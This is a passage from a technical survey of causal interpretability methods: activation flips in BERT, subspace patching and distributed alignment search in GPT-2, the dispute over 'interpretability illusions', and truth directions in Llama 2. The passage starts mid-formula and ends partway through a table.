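$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

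Since the directions are perpendicular, classifier $i$ gives $h^{+}$ a score of $\alpha |w_i \cdot h|$ and $h^{-}$ a score of $-\alpha |w_i \cdot h|$. If the classifiers have no offset, all $m$ predict the new value. With $\alpha = 1$, each component keeps its original size and changes sign only where necessary. The main experiments used $m = 8$ and $\alpha = 4$, which makes each component four times its original size.

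They tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the verb as inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers" instead. The sentences used to find the directions were all in the past tense, so the edit was less likely to change number directly.

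The flip worked in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's 12. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points. The flip had no significant effect when the clause boundary shouldn't matter, as when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Flips in ten random subspaces did not produce this pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one.

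A linear probe detected the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the word vectors, but the edit had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the null results in the other layers are harder to interpret, because a linear edit can miss information that nonlinear layers use.

AlterRep can also correct mistakes, which erasure is poorly suited to do. In sentences where BERT had given the wrong verb form a higher probability than the correct one, marking the verb as outside the clause lowered the probability of error by up to 16 percentage points. In some settings, it made the correct form more likely than the wrong one in up to 30% of these cases. This is close to Harding's proposed test for misrepresentation, since it suggests that BERT sometimes made the mistake because it had encoded the verb as inside the clause.

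Another difficulty with erasure is that the absence of a feature can have a meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find number features in Pythia-70M. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. Editing the singular features was less effective, and the results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models seem to treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. Erasing the plural features would then make the model treat the subject as singular, while a researcher might describe the activation as containing no number information.

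Flips have their own risks. Very large values of $\alpha$ raised BERT's error rate even on the control sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that turning up one feature at the end of a sentence with a relative clause reliably promoted plural verbs. In unedited sentences, however, the feature's strength followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not that of the main subject, so the model wasn't using the feature to make the main verb agree, even though it could respond to it.

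### When other words hold a copy

The relative-clause flip changed BERT's predictions only modestly. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect by flipping number itself. Their edit subtracts a multiple of the activation's component in a subspace found by INLP:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j.$$

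Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases the component, and $\alpha = 2$ flips its sign. If number is the only information BERT uses, erasure should bring accuracy to about 50%, and a successful flip should bring it close to zero.

Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. Flipping number in every word at layer 8, with $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, made it choose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. When number was flipped only in the subject, BERT still chose the right verb 57.5% of the time.

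The difference came from sentences with a second cue. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main subject is singular. Flipping the number encoded in that word, in any layer up to the sixth, brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and flipping "author" alone had no effect. Flipping both words also had no effect, which suggests that BERT had already spread the information to other words.

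These results also help explain why Hanna and colleagues' flip failed at the subject. Hanna and colleagues reflected the activation along one direction, while Hao and Linzen changed eight directions and pushed each component four times as far to the other side. Lasri and colleagues needed between 17 and 70 directions to erase number from nouns. A single reflection probably left enough information about the subject's original number for BERT to use.

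Such a large edit might have changed more than number, so Hao and Linzen applied it to words that are neither nouns nor verbs. BERT predicted these words no worse than before. The same edit in a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied BERT's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average.

In layers 10 to 12, editing along directions learned at the subject had no effect, even when the researchers edited every word. Editing along directions learned at the masked verb reduced accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. It also shows that an edit can easily have no effect because it targets the wrong direction, even when the model uses the property.

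### When one activation holds two copies

A similar problem arises when a single activation contains more than one copy of a property. In the three-coordinate example at the start, the probe read one copy and the model used the other.

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found signs of such copying in BERT. They split each 768-dimensional activation at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like bits), the second carried 2.6, and the whole activation carried 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the whole would have carried about 4.8.

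Their solution is to train the probe with *dropout*, which sets a random selection of the inputs to zero at each training step. A probe that relies on a single copy then fails whenever dropout removes it. For a linear probe trained with squared error, the effect can be written exactly. If dropout removes each input $x_i$ with probability $p$ and scales up the remaining inputs to compensate, the expected error is

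$$\Big(y - \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2.$$

Suppose $x_1 = x_2 = y$, so that the probe has two perfect copies of its target. Weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(½, ½)$ both make the first term zero, but the second term is twice as large for $(1, 0)$. Training therefore favours an even split, and an edit based on the probe will change both copies.

Tucker and colleagues used nonlinear probes for the shape of the grammatical tree and tested them on ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall", the verb should be plural if its subject is "the girl and the dog" and singular if its subject is only "the dog". They edited the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the readings, then checked whether BERT's choice of verb changed to match. With ordinary probes, the edits worked when the probe measured distances between words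 in the tree but had little or no effect when it measured each word's depth. Both kinds of probe produced clear effects when trained with dropout.

The difference was larger in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, where earlier work had found no sign that the model used grammatical structure. At layer 2, edits based on an ordinary distance probe changed the answer probabilities by at most 2 points, while edits based on a probe with a dropout rate of 0.5 changed them by about 20 points. The probes with dropout were a better guide to what the model used, although they were less accurate at their own task.

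A probe that reads more dimensions produces an edit that changes more of them, so the edit is more likely to change something else too. But the answers moved towards whichever reading the researchers had chosen, which random damage would not cause. Pushing the activations towards the correct reading also improved the model's answers to a set of grammatically difficult questions.

The method found no effect in two models trained on natural language inference. On the ambiguous sentences, both always answered that the first sentence implied the second, and no edit moved their probabilities by more than 1 point. One model had extra training on sentences designed to require attention to grammar and scored 99% on sentences of that kind. Giving it the correct grammatical tree did not change that score, but it had almost no room to improve, so pushing it towards the wrong tree would have been a better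 test.

### Syntax probes and behaviour in 32 models

If probes find information that models use, we might expect models with more accurate probes to handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. They used three kinds of linear probe to try to recover the links between words in the grammatical sentence's syntax tree.

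Accuracy on the three probes did not significantly predict a model's overall BLiMP accuracy. The best probe explained about 5% of the variation between models after adjustment for sample size ($p = 0.117$). For subject–verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative and far from significant. Two of the probes did predict how well models matched pronouns such as "herself" to the right noun. But a control probe, trained only to recover similarities between word vectors, also predicted one of the grammatical skills, so isolated correlations may not mean much.

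Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult sets, whether the probe found the one link that should decide the answer, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in about 40% to 60% of pairs, roughly as often as two coin tosses would differ.

This is good evidence against using probe accuracy to rank models by grammatical ability. It is much weaker evidence about whether any model uses the structure the probes decode. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. The best overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so the effective sample is smaller than 32.

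Every model could be using its grammatical tree even if the correlation were exactly zero. A linear probe might recover the tree more easily from some models than from others, and BLiMP scores might differ because of rare words or other difficulties. The researchers also chose the layer where each probe was most accurate, and the experiments on BERT show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information at that layer.

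Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. They argue that because they found no correlation, there is no cause to investigate. But a causal link can exist without such a correlation. In Hanna and colleagues' sentences, late-layer probes decode the subject's number with high accuracy from both the masked verb and the adjective. Accuracy hardly differs between the two words, which leaves little to correlate, yet swapping the masked verb's activation changes BERT's answer and swapping the adjective's does not.

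## Swapping a subspace in GPT-2 and the false positives it can give

Swapping a word's whole activation shows where BERT uses the subject's number, but not which part of the activation carries it. Subspace patching narrows the swap to a few directions. Call the activation from the original run $h_b$ (the base) and the activation from a run on another input $h_s$ (the source). For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

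$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v.$$

The component along $v$ now has the source's value, and everything perpendicular to $v$ keeps the base's value. For a larger subspace, the formula becomes $h' = h_b + VV^\top(h_s - h_b)$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Unlike AlterRep, the method has no strength setting, because the new value comes from a real run.

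Even if the patch changes the output exactly as a different value of the property would, this does not prove that the model stores the property along $v$ and uses it.

### Learning the direction from the output

A researcher could patch along a probe's direction, but *distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns a direction from the outputs it should produce. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method. It starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, and with one variable in that algorithm:

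1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input. The result is the target output.
2. Patch the network's activation from source to base in a candidate subspace, and compare the output with the target.
3. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of input pairs for which the patched network gives the target output.

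One of their examples, small enough to check by hand, is a network that computes "$p$ and $q$" from inputs coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden values are $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, and the source input has $p = q = 1$, so taking $p$ from the source should change the output to "true". Copying $h_1$ alone gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Patching along $(0.94, 0.34)$ works because the component in that direction equals $p$, and the sum becomes 1.88.

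Geiger and colleagues also reached 100% accuracy with a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, using sentences that differed in a single word. The learned subspace held the two words themselves, since the researchers could split it into a separate representation of each. The perfect score had not revealed this, and the subspace had seemed to encode whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

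### A patch that works through an unused coordinate

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more serious problem. Its example is a network with activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (z, 0, z)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output equals $z$, and the network computes it through $h_3$ alone. The output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero for every input.

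Now patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source with value $z'$. The component along $v$ is $z/\sqrt{2}$ in the base and $z'/\sqrt{2}$ in the source, so

$$h' = (z, 0, z) + \frac{z' - z}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\frac{z + z'}{2},\ \frac{z' - z}{2},\ z\right).$$

The output is $2 \cdot \frac{z' - z}{2} + z = z'$. The patch gives exactly the source's answer without touching $h_3$. With $z = 1$ and $z' = 5$, the possible patches compare as follows:

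| Patched part | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $h_2$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $h_3$ | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |
| Whole activation | $(5, 0, 5)$ | 5 |

Patching along $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_1$ *causally disconnected*, because no edit along it can change the output. They call a direction like $h_2$ *dormant*, because it could change the output but hardly varies between inputs. A mixture of the two varies with $z$ because of $h_1$ and affects the output because of $h_2$. Patching along the mixture uses the variation in $h_1$ to set $h_2$ to a value that no input produces.

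If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the dormant coordinate by $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$ times the difference in the disconnected coordinate. The factor $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$ is largest at 45°, where it equals one half. DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, so it can find mixtures of the two without any sign that something is wrong.

### Name position in GPT-2 Small

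Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Their task was *indirect object identification*. Each sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary".

Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how the model does this. At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal to the residual stream indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in later layers read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

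An MLP suits the experiment because researchers know exactly which part of its activation has no effect. GPT-2 Small's MLPs have 3,072 hidden values, which affect the rest of the model only through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with 768 outputs. The nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it cannot affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction for name position in the MLP's hidden values. They then removed the direction's nullspace component and patched along the remainder. If the model itself uses the learned direction, removing that component should barely change the patch's effect.

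They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. Every direction there can be read by at least one later component, so they removed only the part of their direction that three name mover heads cannot read when computing their attention scores.

The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model give the repeated name a higher score. The main measure is the percentage by which the patch reduces the difference between the two names' scores. At 100% the names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model predicted the wrong name.

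| Patched part | MLP: reduction | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, unreadable part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unreadable part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the unreadable part of the learned direction, which provably has no effect of its own, eliminates most of the patch's effect. Patching all 3,072 values makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, even though the whole activation includes the learned direction. The direction's readable and unreadable parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal (45°) mixture that the theory predicts.

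The residual-stream direction passes the same test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The only heads whose output along the residual-stream direction depended on name order were the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the signal.

One direction might not be enough to capture what the MLP represents, so Makelov and colleagues also tried 100-dimensional subspaces. The reduction in the MLP was 62%, but it fell to 17% when they separated the readable and unreadable parts of each direction and patched both. In the residual stream, the same step changed the reduction from 190% to 200%.

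In their most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the hidden values of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This reduced the score difference more than the direction from the trained MLP did. The random MLP was never trained, so the patch's success can't be evidence that the real MLP learned to represent the order of the names. The patch needs only an activation that varies with name order and an output matrix that can write in the direction the name movers read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and another that reads it.

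### Facts in GPT-2 XL

Their second experiment changed facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. They took 40 pairs of facts of the same type, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained one direction for each pair in the MLP activation at the last token of the landmark's name. Patching along that direction very often changed the answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the unreadable part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

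These false positives may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that don't seem to store it. Hase and colleagues (2023) found this with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that changes a fact by adding a matrix, the product of one column and one row, to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues built an edit to a single direction in the activations that closely imitates ROME in layers 20 to 35. Without its unreadable part, the edit raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the maximum possible increase. They did not rescale the direction after removing that part, so some of this loss comes from the edit being smaller. Still, the fact that a layer's output can be made to change a fact does not imply that the layer stored it.

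### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these cases illusions and consider the evidence from real models weak, but they don't dispute the arithmetic.

Their first argument is that even a good direction can fail the removal test. In the three-coordinate example, the network computes its answer through $h_3$. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a readable part of $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector without rescaling it moves the output only 20% of the way to $z'$, so the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion too.

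But the 20% comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales both parts and say that this makes the discrepancy larger. The opposite is true. At length 1 the readable part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it moves the output by

$$\frac{z' - z}{\sqrt{5}} \cdot \frac{2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{5}} = z' - z,$$

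which is the full effect. The trouble is that the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same readable part up to length, so it also passes. A network with one output number has only one readable direction, and the rescaled test cannot tell any two directions apart. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 readable dimensions, which gives the test room to fail, and there it did.

A deeper objection concerns what counts as the network's real structure. Rotate the first two coordinates of the example to $u_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The output becomes

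$$\sqrt{2}\,u_1 - \sqrt{2}\,u_2 + h_3 = z - z + z.$$

In these coordinates, the network has two paths that cancel and one that doesn't, and the patch along $u_1$ changes one of the cancelling paths. Nothing in linear algebra makes the original coordinates more real than the rotated ones. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, and that patches that use this variation reveal facts about the network's geometry. If researchers could confirm such cases in real models, they would regard them as evidence of "latent causal structure".

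Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that the choice of coordinates in the small example is arbitrary and that they have no definition of a true explanation. For GPT-2, however, they argue that the rotation that makes the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's activation with other parts of the model, and heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weight result supports them here, because it shows that such pairs of paths exist even without training.

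The two groups also disagree about how to score a patch. Wu and colleagues conclude from an interchange accuracy of 4.2% that DAS found nothing in the MLP, since GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of the sentences right. They point out that the score difference can halve without changing any prediction, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The average difference on the test sentences is much larger, though, at about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a patch to one component to flip the answer, since four heads write the position signal together. Both points seem right. A researcher who required high accuracy would have rejected this MLP direction, but would also miss real contributions from components that each supply only part of a signal.

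Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. It only had to match the algorithm "return the source's answer", and gradient descent can probably find many directions that do this for one pair. Wu and colleagues would accept a direction as evidence if it matched a more interesting algorithm on many pairs it had not been trained on. Makelov and colleagues also want evidence from inside the model that the patch does not depend on a part of the direction that later components cannot read, and that the direction connects components that write the signal to components that read it.

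The two groups agree about name position in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues trained their own DAS directions and reached 70% accuracy after layer 8 but only 4% in that layer's MLP. They also report a result that Makelov and colleagues would probably distrust. In the values gathered by the attention heads in layer 9, swapping a learned 20-dimensional subspace for the correct name gave 13% accuracy, while swapping the whole activation gave 0%. Wu and colleagues treat this as something DAS found and the cruder swap missed, but the pattern is the same as in the MLP.

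Despite the disagreement, Geiger, who was lead author of DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

The patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is a false positive by the definition of "used" that applies to probes. Changing only the copy of $z$ in $h_1$ has no effect, and the patch works only because it also gives $h_2$ an unnatural value. Wu and colleagues can still be right that the patch reveals something real about what the network could be made to do.

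### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching along $v$ changes the output by

$$(v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the other effects add up to a negative number. The formula is exact in the three-coordinate example, where, with $z' - z = 1$, the effects along $u_1$, $u_2$ and $h_3$ are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1.

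The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. It equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert\big),$$

or about 2.08 in the example, more than twice the effect of swapping the whole activation. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends towards such directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation reproduces the source's answer exactly. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, swapping along some single direction could exceed this full effect, and the direction learned by DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the training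 objective, to match the full effect, the learned direction's effect differed from it by a median of 3%.

They also patched the residual stream at 18,221 combinations of layer and word position in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although the whole swap had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap at one other position in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the full effect. Makelov and colleagues had recommended the residual stream as less prone to illusions, but these results suggest that working there isn't enough to prevent them.

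Much of the excess inside the models came from changes in attention. Patching a subspace can make later heads attend more to the edited word, even when swapping the word's whole activation would not. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the excess.

A direction is not necessarily wrong if swapping it has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. Swapping the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the score difference by 140.7%, while swapping the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%. The misleading direction in the three-coordinate example has exactly the same effect as the whole swap, so comparing effect sizes would not show that it is misleading.

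### Checks on a successful patch

Researchers can check whether the patched activation resembles one that the model produces by itself. Copying a real value along $v$ doesn't guarantee this, since the patched activation $(3, 2, 1)$ has a value of $h_2$ that never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless departures from natural activations, which don't affect behaviour, from harmful ones that open hidden pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, turns this into an automatic check. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's natural activations and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

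$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags activations with $D > 2$ and treats them as harmful if the patch also produces at least 10% of the effect under study. The right threshold depends on the number of dimensions. For a normally distributed activation with 768 coordinates, a typical value of $D$ is about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything.

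Choosing subspaces differently can also avoid unnatural combinations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that carry nearly independent information, instead of those with the largest patching effect. In the three-coordinate example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are always equal, so this method would not separate them. It would also keep $h_1$ and $h_3$ together, because both equal $z$, so it would not show which one the network reads.

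Testing on new inputs guards against directions that fit only their training examples. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, it did noticeably better on those sentences than on others. But testing on new inputs doesn't detect the illusion itself. Makelov and colleagues had evaluated the misleading MLP direction on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were absent from training. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that, on a two-name version of the task, DAS still exceeded the full effect on unseen templates in all 13 models they checked.

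Testing the parts of the direction separately therefore also matters. In an MLP, researchers can patch the readable part, rescaled to length 1, and then the whole activation. In the residual stream, where the unreadable part is harder to define, they can check which components write along the direction and which read it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation next to the effect of patching each learned subspace, and not counting the latter as evidence of use when patching the whole activation has no effect. This rule can miss real signals that cancel within a component, so a null result from patching the whole activation can't settle the dispute about what such signals mean.

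## Truth in Llama 2, with mass-mean and logistic regression directions

A probe's direction comes only from activations and labels, whereas DAS searches for a direction that changes the model's answer as predicted. If adding a probe's direction to an activation also has this effect, it can't be the result of such a search. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran this kind of test on the truth of statements, using a logistic regression probe's direction and the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. The two classify about equally well, but in Meta's Llama 2 13B, the mean difference changed the model's answers far more.

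### The statements

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial factual statements, so that a probe's errors would not just reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Each dataset follows one template. For the false statements about cities, they sampled wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

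A probe for truth might also detect whether text is probable. The last column of the table shows how strongly truth correlates with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to each statement.

| Dataset | Template | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "[word]" means "[English word]". | 0.95 |
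| Negated translations | The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[English word]". | −0.89 |

The correlation is negative for negated statements because a model given "The city of Paris is not in" still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

Two more datasets compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with "larger than" and one with "smaller than". A control dataset, called *likely*, contains 10,000 passages with no factual statements. The original LLaMA 13B generated these passages, and each ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one.

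### Where the model holds the truth value

To find which activations affect the model's answer, Marks and Tegmark gave it two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run where the last statement was "The city of Toronto is in Canada," which is true. For each replacement, they recorded how much the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

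Swaps had an effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activation presumably encodes which city it is. The second was the end of the prompt, where the activation already encodes the answer, since applying the output matrix to it directly gives tokens such as "True". The third was the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), where Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the model stores the statement's truth value. They trained their probes on activations at the full stop, from the last layer where swapping them had an effect (layer 15 in Llama 2 13B).

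The swap alone can't confirm this hypothesis, because it also copies whatever else differs between Chicago and Toronto. The location also varies, since in Llama 2 70B the full stop played this role for cities but not for translations.

### Two directions from the same activations

Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations of the true and false statements. The *mass-mean* direction is their difference, and the simplest mass-mean probe scores an activation $x$ by its component along it:

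$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\delta^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version for test data that resemble the training data:

$$p_{\text{iid}}(x) = \sigma(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean. The correction gives less weight to directions along which statements of the same class differ a lot. Classifying with this correction is linear discriminant analysis. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The corrected probe therefore classifies statements much like a logistic regression probe, but Marks and Tegmark add the uncorrected $\delta$ when they edit activations.

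They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a direction that gives the two statements in each pair probabilities that add up to 1.

The choice of method matters little for classification. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained mass-mean, logistic regression and two other kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. From the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards, all four kinds performed almost the same, and the choice of model mattered more. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.

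### Why logistic regression tilts away

Marks and Tegmark explain the difference between the two directions with a drawing of hypothetical data, which has the same geometry as the earlier INLP example. Let truth be $z = \pm 1$, let $n$ be another feature independent of truth, and let the activation be $(z + n,\ n)$. Changing $z$ then moves the activation horizontally, and changing $n$ moves it along a 45-degree diagonal.

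When plotted, the false statements form a diagonal streak, and the true statements form a parallel streak two units to the right. The best boundary runs between the streaks, parallel to them. Logistic regression's direction is perpendicular to this boundary, so it points down and to the right, along $(1, -1)$, at 45 degrees to the truth direction. Projecting onto this direction cancels $n$, so the classification is perfect.

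The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which points exactly along the truth direction because $n$ averages out within each class. But it makes a worse probe, because projecting activations onto it gives $z + n$, which has the wrong sign whenever $n$ has the opposite sign to $z$ and a larger magnitude.

The mean difference recovers the truth direction only if the other feature, $n$, is unrelated to truth. If $n$ averages ½ in true statements and −½ in false ones, the mean difference is $(3, 1)$, which mixes the two features. Projecting onto $(1, -1)$ still separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

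The city statements probably have this problem. In one layer of Llama 2 13B, the axis that separates true from false city statements is roughly perpendicular to the axis for their negated versions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents how closely a city and a country are associated, which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement should largely average this feature out.

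### Adding the direction

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model labelled examples of Spanish translations followed by an unlabelled one, such as the false claim that "uno" means "floor". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the unlabelled statement, in the layers where swaps had worked, and measured $PD$, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE.

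Their score is the *normalized indirect effect*,

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where $PD^-$ and $PD^+$ are the averages for false and true statements without an edit, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements after the edit. If the averages are −0.6 and +0.6, for example, an edit that brings false statements to +0.3 scores 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. For the opposite switch, they subtracted the direction from true statements and changed the formula to match.

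Marks and Tegmark tested four training sets of true and false statements in Llama 2 13B and 70B. With probes trained on cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 on the false-to-true switch in the 13B model, while logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Averaged over both switches, the mean difference scored higher than logistic regression in seven of the eight combinations of model and training set, although logistic regression scored higher in some of the individual comparisons at 70B.

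The first version of the paper compared Llama 2 13B with the original LLaMA 13B. Some of its scores differ from the final ones, but it shows a similar gap in both models:

| Training data and method | LLaMA 13B, false to true | LLaMA 13B, true to false | Llama 2 13B, false to true | Llama 2 13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
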